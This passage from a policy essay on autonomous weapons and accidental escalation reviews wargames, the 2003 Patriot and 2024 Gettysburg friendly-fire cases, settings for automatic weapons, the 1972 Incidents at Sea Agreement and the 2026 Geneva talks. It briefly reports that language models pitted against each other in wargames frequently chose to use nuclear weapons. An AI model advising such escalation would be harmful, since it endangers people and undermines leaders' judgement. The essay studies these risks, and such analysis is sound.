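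Models can also play the enemy against people. In a game about an Arctic crisis in November 2025, officers serving as NATO military attachés faced an opponent run by AI. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) used the game to examine whether such an opponent could behave realistically and coherently. If it can, researchers could run more games with fewer people.

These games are weak evidence about weapons that react in seconds. A language model in the games reads a written account of a crisis and chooses a policy, often for several days ahead. Making the model more or less aggressive would not change which objects a Phalanx gun shoots at, or how often it fires by mistake. A leader would also normally decide whether to follow a model's advice to use force, whereas the danger of a flash war is that nobody has time to act.

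P. W. Singer, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, thinks governments will not let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. He argues that AI could still make people more likely to start a war, and lists machine speed as one of three ways this could happen. The war games played by AI models are more relevant to what happens after a mistaken shot, if a leader asks a chatbot how to respond.

### What each game varied

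The studies appear to disagree about whether autonomous weapons are dangerous, but they changed different things.

| Study | What differed between games | Who set the pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | No comparison, since every side had autonomous systems | Machines, through the game's rules | Speed led to inadvertent escalation |
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | People | Milder retaliation for a drone |
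| CSIS | What players knew about a rival's AI | People | No observable effect on strategy |
| Hoover, 2023–24 | Accuracy, crew training and China's reaction | People, planning for a week | Only China's reaction had a detectable effect |
| Payne | Which models faced each other | Language models, in turns | Frequent use of nuclear weapons |

Only RAND's game had machines acting faster than the human players could follow, and it was the only one of the human games in the table without a comparison. The better-controlled studies let people set the pace, so they can neither confirm nor rule out RAND's result about speed. They are evidence about how people judge a machine, a loss or a rival.

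One reason for this gap is that combat and politics need different kinds of game. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns analysts against using a game built to simulate combat to study deterrence or the control of escalation. The two purposes require such different information that a single game can hardly treat both rigorously. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) built a combat game by adapting a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Their game examines how such vehicles perform once a battle has begun, so it does not test whether they would start one.

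### A more telling experiment

A better test would run the same crisis many times and change only the weapon's mode or the time a person has to intervene. Two small forces, each with a crewed ship, a shore battery and some drones, could face each other across a strait. A computer would simulate the sensors and weapons in real time, so no referee would have to guess what happened within two seconds. At an unpredictable moment, one side's sensors would falsely report an attack.

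The experiment would need at least four versions, with the same positions, sensors and orders in each:

1. A person on each side has to approve every shot.
2. One side's weapons fire automatically and the other's need approval.
3. Both sides' weapons fire automatically.
4. Both sides' weapons fire automatically, but wait 30 seconds before returning fire so that a person can cancel it.

The fourth version separates the effect of time from the effect of handing the decision to software. Some runs should include a real attack, and others no alarm. Otherwise the players would soon learn to ignore every warning, and a force that never fired would look perfect. The designers should decide in advance what counts as serious escalation, such as hitting a crewed ship or a land target after a false alarm.

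Suppose serious escalation follows 10 percent of false alarms when people approve each shot and 30 percent when both sides' weapons fire automatically. Researchers would need about 62 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Comparing just these two versions would take 124 games and 248 teams, about five times as many teams as Hoover had.

Much of the work can be done without teams, however. Researchers could measure in a simulator how quickly trained operators approve or cancel a shot and how often they are right, then use those figures in thousands of computer runs. They could also measure g, the average number of shots that each shot draws in reply, for each side. If none of 3,000 runs led to a runaway exchange, the rule of thumb used for the Vincennes would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. That estimate would cover only the faults included in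 the simulation, so some runs should include errors that affect many weapons at once, such as the glint of sunlight that fools twenty drones.

The worry about speed would gain strong support if serious escalation were much more common when both sides were automatic and fell again when the weapons had to wait 30 seconds. The case would weaken if, over enough runs to detect a difference, the automatic versions escalated no more often than the first version, or if they escalated less often because the software read the sensors more accurately than tired people did.

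A third possible outcome is that the version with human approval might escalate as often as the automatic one because operators approve almost everything within a second or two. That would mean that a person with so little time adds no protection, though it could easily be misread as evidence that automatic weapons are safe. The fourth version would show whether 30 seconds is enough time for a person to make a difference.

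An experiment with a false alarm tests what players do once shooting seems to have started, so pre-emption needs a separate experiment. Players acting as governments could strike first, before any alarm. All teams would be told the same thing about the rival's intentions, but some teams would also be told that its weapons could destroy most of their force within minutes and without human approval. If those teams struck first more often, the result would support the argument that speed makes attacking first more tempting. Players may take risks that real leaders would not, but this applies to both groups, so a difference between them would still be informative.

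## Setting the weapon's mode, limits and stops

Armed forces have to choose settings for their automatic weapons long before anyone runs experiments like these. Almost every setting that makes a mistaken shot less likely also reduces protection against a real attack, and a commander can often estimate by how much.

### What each limit costs

In manual mode a person picks the target and gives the order to fire. In an approval mode the computer proposes a target and waits for a person to accept it. The delay from approvals grows with the number of incoming missiles. If each approval takes 5 seconds, a crew could approve 13 shots in a row in the 69-second window calculated earlier for a slow missile, but only two in the 14 seconds for a fast one. Letting one approval cover a group of missiles removes most of the delay, but the crew could then approve firing on a harmless aircraft that has strayed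 into the group.

Limits on target types work best when few harmless things resemble the target. Suppose a ship's gun may fire by itself only at objects flying below 50 m and faster than 200 m/s. It will not fire at a fishing boat or an airliner in normal flight. It also will not fire at slow drones or explosive motorboats, so the crew has to handle those.

A time limit reduces the hours in which a fault can do harm. If a gun in automatic mode would fire wrongly once in 10,000 hours on average, leaving it in that mode for a six-month deployment gives about a 35 percent chance of at least one wrong firing. If the captain uses automatic mode only for a 20-hour passage through a dangerous strait, the chance is 0.2 percent, but the ship will respond more slowly to an attack at any other time. Limits on area work similarly. Cutting the radius for automatic launches from 20 km to 5 km shrinks the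 area to a sixteenth, but the ship loses the early shots that leave time for a second try if the first misses.

A force can build a circuit breaker into its own weapons by limiting how many shots each can fire before a person must renew permission. If the limit is four, one fault can cause at most four wrong shots. But if the enemy fires five missiles, the last may arrive while the weapon is waiting for permission. The limit should therefore exceed the largest volley the enemy is likely to fire.

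Forbidding automatic return fire usually weakens the defence less. Suppose an enemy launcher fires one rocket a minute and a person takes a minute to approve a shot at it. The delay allows one extra rocket, and if the defence stops nine in ten, that adds an average of a tenth of a hit. Against a launcher that empties all its tubes in 20 seconds, the delay adds even less, because an automatic reply would probably also arrive too late. The restriction gives people back control of the reply rate, which determines whether an exchange of fire can escalate out of control.

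A weapon can also hold fire by default when its data conflict, for example when a track looks like a missile but a transponder replies as an airliner. An attacker who can fake a friendly reply will exploit this. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the Pentagon's 2012 policy listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon about the reverse problem, in which an adversary manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians. Holding fire makes that harder. The default therefore suits contacts that may have people aboard better than it suits objects flying just above the sea.

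Keeping the ship farther away gives people more time whatever the other settings are, but the ship's task may make that impossible. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 km wide at its narrowest, so a ship escorting tankers through it will come within 20 km of a shore.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the best-documented case of settings that did not fit the conditions. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a CNAS essay (2017) by a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. During the invasion, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and not aircraft, but their crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

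At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, and the crew, with about one minute to decide, fired.

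The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and lack of a transponder reply. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have checked for simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them.

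The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A person still took part in the decision to fire. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and its only link was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and fired at a range of 25 km.

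According to the board, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had one minute, which was enough time to avoid the mistake, but their training discouraged them from waiting.

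American investigators emphasised the transponder's failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings that this failure had led the system to misidentify the jet, and that the crew had followed its rules when it fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules as a contributory factor.

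On 2 April another battery shot down the American F/A-18 described earlier, killing its pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, reviewed both cases and that of the American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. It judged the batteries' missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage.

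The batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were friendly fire, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. Because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate per flight led to a large share of mistaken engagements.

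Safeguards that seem unlikely to fail together can still do so over tens of thousands of flights. Suppose 1 percent of friendly flights have a dead transponder and, independently, 1 in 1,000 follows a path that looks like a missile's. In 41,000 flights, both would occur on the same flight about 0.4 times on average. If the approved route home makes 1 flight in 100 look like a missile, the average rises to about four. The British board found that planners might have chosen a different route for the Tornado if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

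The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) make the strongest case for firing early. Failing to stop a ballistic missile could kill thousands, whereas firing at the wrong target would kill fewer than ten people, and some Iraqi missiles took only three or four minutes to arrive. If a mistaken shot would kill 10 people and a missed missile 1,000, the rule for weighing the two mistakes would justify firing when the chance of a real attack was only about 1 percent.

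That reasoning does not apply to the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery's radar rather than a city or a crowded camp. If the missile would have killed five soldiers and the jet carried two people, the threshold is 2 ÷ 7, or 29 percent. Losing the radar would also have exposed other troops to ballistic missiles, which lowers the threshold somewhat. But the risks in the two situations were still very different, and a crew trained to fire at once in both was treating them the same way.

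The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Royal Air Force's commander called for a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004 the ministry said that the recommendations were being carried out. Patriot's software took longer, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, describes a version with improvements in telling friend from enemy that entered operational testing in September 2016.

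More control is of little use to operators who cannot follow what is in the air. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

### Whether a supervising person helps

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of missiles from the United States to be a malfunction. Such missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and ground radars would have detected them well before then. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, but he did not control any weapons.

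He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. But he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. The radars detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov's one good decision cannot establish how often human supervisors get it right, although his case is often told as proof that people should supervise machines. His superiors might also have caught the error themselves. Comparing his case with the Patriot crew's is more useful, because it suggests that extra time helps a supervisor who has something else to check. Petrov had several minutes and grounds for doubt that did not come from the satellites. The Patriot crew had a minute, and its display, the silent transponder and its training all pointed toward firing.

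Automation bias can make people act on a machine's false alarm or overlook a threat because no alarm sounds. Even diligent operators can have this bias. An operator who has seen a system classify 500 tracks correctly has good reason to believe the next classification, and checking it takes time. But those 500 tracks may not include a friendly jet that flies like a missile, so the operator's confidence may come only from easier cases.

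An override can exist in name only even if the operator is attentive. Suppose it takes 1 second to notice an alert, 2 to read the display, 5 to compare it with another source and 1 to press the stop button. A proper check, including pressing the button, takes 9 seconds. With only 4 seconds, the operator can read the display and press the button but has no time to find out whether the display is wrong.

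Whether such a person helps depends on how often the override stops wrong shots and how often it stops right ones. Let v be the share of wrong shots the supervisor stops and r the share of right ones. As before, p is the chance that the contact is attacking, M the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a wrong shot. Compared with letting the weapon fire every time, the average gain per engagement is:

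(1 − p) × F × v − p × M × r

In the earlier warning system example, 9 percent of flagged contacts were attackers and losing the ship was 20 times as bad as a wrong shot. A supervisor with a full minute might stop 80 percent of wrong shots and 10 percent of right ones, for a net gain of about 0.55F per flagged contact, where F is the harm from one wrong shot. With 4 seconds, the same supervisor might be guessing and stop 10 percent of each, for a net loss of about 0.09F. On these figures, a supervisor has to be at least about twice as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one to be worth having.

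A force can measure both rates by feeding a mix of simulated attacks and harmless tracks into operators' consoles. The harmless tracks should include awkward ones, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. If operators stop shots at the simulated attacks as often as shots at the harmless tracks, the supervision is doing harm, and the force should either give operators more time and information or restrict what the weapon can fire at.

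### Friendly-fire cases since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. Two airmen ejected before one missile destroyed their aircraft. The other missile passed a plane length or two behind a second jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

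The Navy's investigators found that the captain decided to fire, and that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. But he lacked important evidence because equipment had failed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification system, which would have shown that the jets were friendly, was not working and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data network that shares aircraft positions had also broken down repeatedly. A Navy officer said the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

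This is evidence that faulty automation can mislead a person who is fully in control of the weapon. It doesn't show how well Aegis would have chosen targets by itself, and software using the same bad data could have made the same mistake.

Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired its two missiles about a minute apart, so only an order within that minute could have prevented the second launch. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. A navy that relies on people to stop a weapon should therefore run drills that time the whole process, from the first call to stop until the weapon is safe.

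Much less is known about two cases from 2026. In one, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March, and all six Americans aboard survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery. But people familiar with the case suspect that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. No public finding connects the shootdowns with automatic fire.

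On 4 December 2026 one American aircraft shot down another, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected safely and that the investigation is still open. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. It has not said whether a pilot's judgement, bad data or software was to blame.

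### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, defined these as uses of force that damage people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage.

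The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic tests against an adversary who uses countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it may not select new targets. Garamone (2023) adds in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

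These requirements cover several of the limits a commander might set, but they contain no figures, such as how many seconds a supervisor needs or how many shots a weapon may fire before it needs approval again. The directive also waives an extra review by senior officials for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks, as long as the weapons select and engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. The waiver is sensible for a gun that shoots at sea-skimming missiles, but it means that much depends on the settings local commanders choose.

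The policy was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A revision ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, but none appears to have been published by early December. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the presidential memorandum. CSIS wants the new version to cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons, even if it is not part of the weapon. This would matter for a network linking several ships, because a captain could require approval for every shot and still see only the targets that the network had already chosen.

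Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon or setting its limits in advance, so the policy leaves commanders about as much freedom as the American one.

The American rules of 2003 let a poorly connected Patriot crew fire in self-defence. Iran's rule was stricter and barred a crew that had lost communications from firing, but the crew that shot down flight 752 broke it. A software lock on the launcher would have been harder to ignore than a rule, but it would also have stopped the crew from defending itself against a real attack.

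### Choosing settings in a tense strait

Suppose a warship is patrolling the middle of a strait 39 km wide, and there may be missile launchers on either shore. Under the assumptions used earlier, the crew would have 42 seconds to decide how to respond to a 300 m/s missile and 5 seconds for a 900 m/s one. The crew has to decide whether to put the last-resort gun in automatic mode for the 20-hour passage.

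If the gun fires wrongly once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a wrong shot during the passage is 0.2 percent. Suppose automatic mode raises the chance of stopping a surprise attack by 50 percentage points, and losing the ship is 20 times as bad as a wrong shot. Automatic mode is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack during the passage exceeds 0.002 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 1 in 5,000. If narrower target criteria make wrong shots ten times rarer, the threshold drops to 1 in 50,000, so a captain with a more selective gun can reasonably switch to automatic mode earlier.

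The table sets out one possible choice for each stage.

| Setting | Peacetime patrol | Crisis | After the first shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort gun | Operator present, automatic mode off | Automatic within 2 km, for low and fast objects only | The same, for 30 minutes at a time |
| Bursts before a person renews permission | One | Six | Six |
| Interceptor missiles | Captain approves each shot | One approval can cover a group of missiles | The same |
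| Contacts that may have people aboard | Hold fire if data conflict | The same | The same, with a check by another ship or aircraft if time allows |
| Return fire | Only on orders from headquarters | Captain may order it | Captain must first confirm the source |
| Position | Middle of the strait | Outside the narrows if the task allows | Farther from the launchers |

In peacetime an attack is probably less likely than 1 in 5,000, so the gun stays out of automatic mode. The slower missile allows 42 seconds to switch modes, which is enough only if an operator is at the console. The operator therefore has to stay there, unlike on the Stark. The faster missile allows 5 seconds, which may not be enough, and the captain accepts that risk. If the crew cannot switch the gun to automatic in time in drills against the slower missile, the setting is too cautious.

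The crew can also prevent the gun from firing and have the computer record which contacts it would have fired at. If the record includes a helicopter or an airliner, the criteria are too broad. If the computer would have fired at none of 300 harmless contacts, that suggests an error rate below about 1 percent. A busy strait requires a much lower limit, so the navy should combine records from many ships.

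In a crisis the chance of attack may be 1 in 100, far above the threshold, so the captain sets the gun to automatic. The narrow criteria matter more then, because airliners and fishing boats may still be using the strait. A limit of six bursts allows for a small volley while limiting the harm a fault can cause. If operators accept every proposed interceptor shot within a second or two, they are probably no longer checking, and the captain should question the approval setting. If the identification system or data network fails, as happened on the Gettysburg, the captain should withdraw group approvals until the crew can again tell which aircraft are friendly.

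When the gun has fired and something has hit the water, the crew does not yet know whether it was a missile. Switching off the gun would be dangerous if it was, because another may follow within seconds. But the gun may have fired by mistake, and then the fault that caused the mistake is still present. Letting the gun fire automatically only at targets close to the ship, and forbidding automatic return fire, protects the crew in either case without sending anything toward the shore.

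The 30-minute limit makes the captain decide whether to renew permission once the crew has had time to look at recordings, search for debris and ask other ships what they saw. The setting is wrong if the gun has fired at more objects than the other sensors can confirm, or if the captain renews permission each time without looking at those sensors' recordings.

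## Agreeing on limits with an adversary

A captain in a tense strait can forbid automatic return fire on one ship but does not control the launchers ashore. In the earlier example, country B prevented a runaway exchange by itself because its weapons fired only 0.4 shots for each incoming shot, while country A's fired 2. If A then buys better sensors and its rate rises to 3, the product of the two rates rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and an exchange can grow even though B has changed nothing.

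B could cut its rate below a third and leave even more attacks unanswered, or it could seek a deal. If both sides accepted a ceiling of 0.9, the product would be 0.81, and B could answer more than twice as many shots as before. But A would have to give up most of its automatic return fire, and it may not think the danger justifies that.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at dangerously close range. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The two governments signed an agreement to prevent such incidents in Moscow in May 1972.

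Ships had to keep clear of each other, avoid hindering the other side's formations and signal their manoeuvres. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Pilots had to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approached the other side's ships and aircraft. Each navy normally gave three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger others, reported incidents through its naval attaché and met the other navy every year to review them.

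The agreement did not limit anyone's weapons, and it needed no inspectors because each crew could see how the other was behaving. The rule about aiming is the most relevant to automatic weapons, since it removed a common false sign of attack.

American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters in the years that followed, and the yearly meetings mostly continued through the hostile early 1980s. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the two navies crowded into the eastern Mediterranean and tracked each other for weeks without a clash. This record is encouraging, but relations were already improving in 1972 and neither government wanted a fight at sea, so nobody can say how much of the calm came from the agreement. The agreement also did little to prevent deliberate contact. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped USS Yorktown and USS Caron in the Black Sea, in waters where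 Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage.

The agreement defined military aircraft as manned and warships as having crews, so its wording did not cover the Reaper drone that a Russian jet hit in 2023.

### Rewriting the rules for machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum where governments share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building it partly on the existing US-Chinese dialogue about maritime incidents, and argues that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends.

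Sharing information might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not slow two swarms that had already started shooting. To do that, the agreement would also need rules that software can follow. Programmers would need numbers in place of phrases like "caution and prudence", which a pilot roughly understands.

One such number is the distance between forces. Suppose two drone swarms fire weapons that fly at 300 m/s, their software reacts one second after a hit, and a person needs a minute from launch to understand what has happened and stop it. For the person to act before the first reply, the weapon must fly for at least 59 seconds, so the swarms must stay about 18 km apart. That is nearly half the width of the Strait of Hormuz at its narrowest. The rule would fail against a battery that detects a rocket at launch and fires back within 10 seconds, so such a battery would need a separate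 rule against automatic return fire.

Other clauses could adapt the 1972 rules more directly. The ban on aiming weapons could become a ban on locking a fire-control radar onto the other side's ships and aircraft outside combat. Unmanned vessels could broadcast that they have no crew, and each side could announce where it plans to use automatic modes.

Precise rules can help an adversary, because if it knows a drone reacts at 18 km, it knows it can operate at 19 km without a response. The 1972 agreement set no fixed minimum distances. Notices also go out of date. If one side replaces its software every month, information exchanged at a yearly meeting may describe software that is no longer in use.

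### Rules that one side adopts alone

In 2024 CNAS and the Hoover Institution used a tabletop game to examine rules for unmanned ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, which is set six years in the future. An American carrier group is supporting the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers have large numbers of small unmanned submarines, surface vessels and aerial drones. Some are controlled by AI and others by remote operators, whose view is limited.

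Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, convened the game because existing rules are poorly suited to unmanned craft. Some require precautions that an unmanned vessel cannot take in the usual way, such as keeping a constant lookout. US-Chinese memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air explicitly cover only craft with crews. Shugart drafted several alternatives for a group of experts to play through, ranging from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

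The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejected or broke them. Shugart gave three reasons. First, the United States would probably program its vehicles that way anyway, so it would give up little. Second, a public declaration would let Washington and its partners set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing. Third, even if Chinese machines behaved unpredictably, American ones would not add to the confusion, so there would be fewer accidents.

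Suppose each side's machines cause five dangerous encounters a year. If the American rules prevent four of the American ones, the total falls from ten to six. That makes the unilateral step worth taking, but Chinese machines would cause five of the remaining six, and the total would fall to two if China adopted the same rules. But if Chinese commanders learn that American drones always give way, and harass them more as a result, China's five could rise to nine, returning the total to ten. A single game among experts cannot show which effect would be larger. Shugart's first reason can also be used for or against a declaration, because one that describes what American vehicles would do anyway changes only what China expects of them.

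His argument is strongest for predictable manoeuvring and clear identification, which protect the side that adopts them whatever its rival does. It is weaker for a delay before return fire. If only one swarm waits 30 seconds before firing back, the exchange still slows down, with two successive replies taking 34 seconds instead of 4. But if the first shot was a real attack, the enemy gets 30 seconds to destroy drones that are not shooting back. Few commanders would accept that risk unless the rival promised the same delay and they had some reason to believe the promise.

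### Promises already made

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They promise to test their systems, train people to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In March 2024 more than 150 representatives from over 50 countries met near Washington to put the principles into practice, Breaking Defense reported.

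An off switch helps in a flash war only if somebody has time to use it, and the declaration doesn't specify how many seconds that person must have. It also has no rules for encounters between two countries' systems. China and Russia did not endorse it, so it does more for allies who might shoot at each other by mistake than for the rivals most likely to fight.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out fully automatic nuclear retaliation, which would be the worst ending to a runaway exchange. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, and it does not cover conventional weapons or the software that warns leaders of an attack. It also does not prevent a leader from delegating launch authority to officers in advance. Even a system like Perimeter might comply, because in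 most accounts duty officers would have made the final decision to launch.

The two governments later joined a consensus report on autonomous weapons at a larger forum in Geneva in September 2026, and China said it hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That is a much looser commitment than rules for their own ships and drones in the South China Sea would be.

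### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States discuss limits on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Its group of government experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

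At the review conference in November, many states wanted to go further and negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. A "framework protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 a.m., the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone.

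The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST reported that the expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. Løvold, who sympathises with the supporters of a treaty, considers it a process that the United States and Russia can veto at any point. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of a list of possible elements, but no state has to accept it.

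The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, already covers autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for extra restrictions, said the weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Supporters of a treaty replied that existing law was not written for machines that make targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to one.

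### Escalation in the draft text

This whole argument is about humanitarian law, and so is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), whose draft of 18 December 2025 never mentions escalation. The draft would ban attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and it would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances.

Two swarms could comply with all of this and still fight a flash war. If all 200 of their shots hit enemy drones over an empty sea, every target would be a military object and no civilian would be in danger. Humanitarian law determines whether an attack is lawful, but it doesn't cover whether the reply will come in two seconds or whether starting the fight was wise.

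Some clauses in the December draft would help anyway. Under it, states should limit how long and where a weapon operates and how many engagements it can undertake by itself, and should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also mentions the risk of "unintended engagements". These measures are meant to keep the use of weapons within the law, but a cap on engagements would also restrain an exchange between machines.

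The effect of such a cap depends on whether it applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. If two swarms of 100 drones have one shot per drone, a limit of one engagement per drone would still allow all 200 shots. A limit of ten automatic return shots per swarm would end the replies after twenty.

A clause banning weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" could apply too, since nobody can test two rival swarms together in advance. In its working paper on the July 2026 draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to keep both this ban and a later requirement for predictability and reliability (ICRC 2026). But the ban refers to effects that humanitarian law requires an attacker to limit, mainly harm to civilians, so a government could argue that it does not cover a runaway exchange at sea.

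On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, including one for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a fuller summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also lists the requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably among the deletions. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

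The Pentagon's own directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, as 谭 also notes. The United States may therefore object less to the safeguards themselves than to accepting them as international commitments. This matters for a deal on escalation because a rule that Washington can rewrite by itself gives a rival little reassurance.

The expert group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the adopted report for the preparatory meeting. He listed the definition of the weapons, humanitarian law, human control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability, but not escalation between states.

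### Comparing a ban with narrower limits

Unlike most supporters of a ban, Altmann and Sauer argue for it on grounds of stability. They prefer a binding prohibition on deploying and using autonomous weapons, similar to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a military practice but not other uses of lasers. They considered three alternatives. They thought a moratorium would be too easy to break because the technology also has civilian uses, and that a code of conduct would address legal concerns but not escalation. The third was an agreement among leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and exclude targets such as nuclear forces, but they thought states would refuse because they would lose too much military capability.

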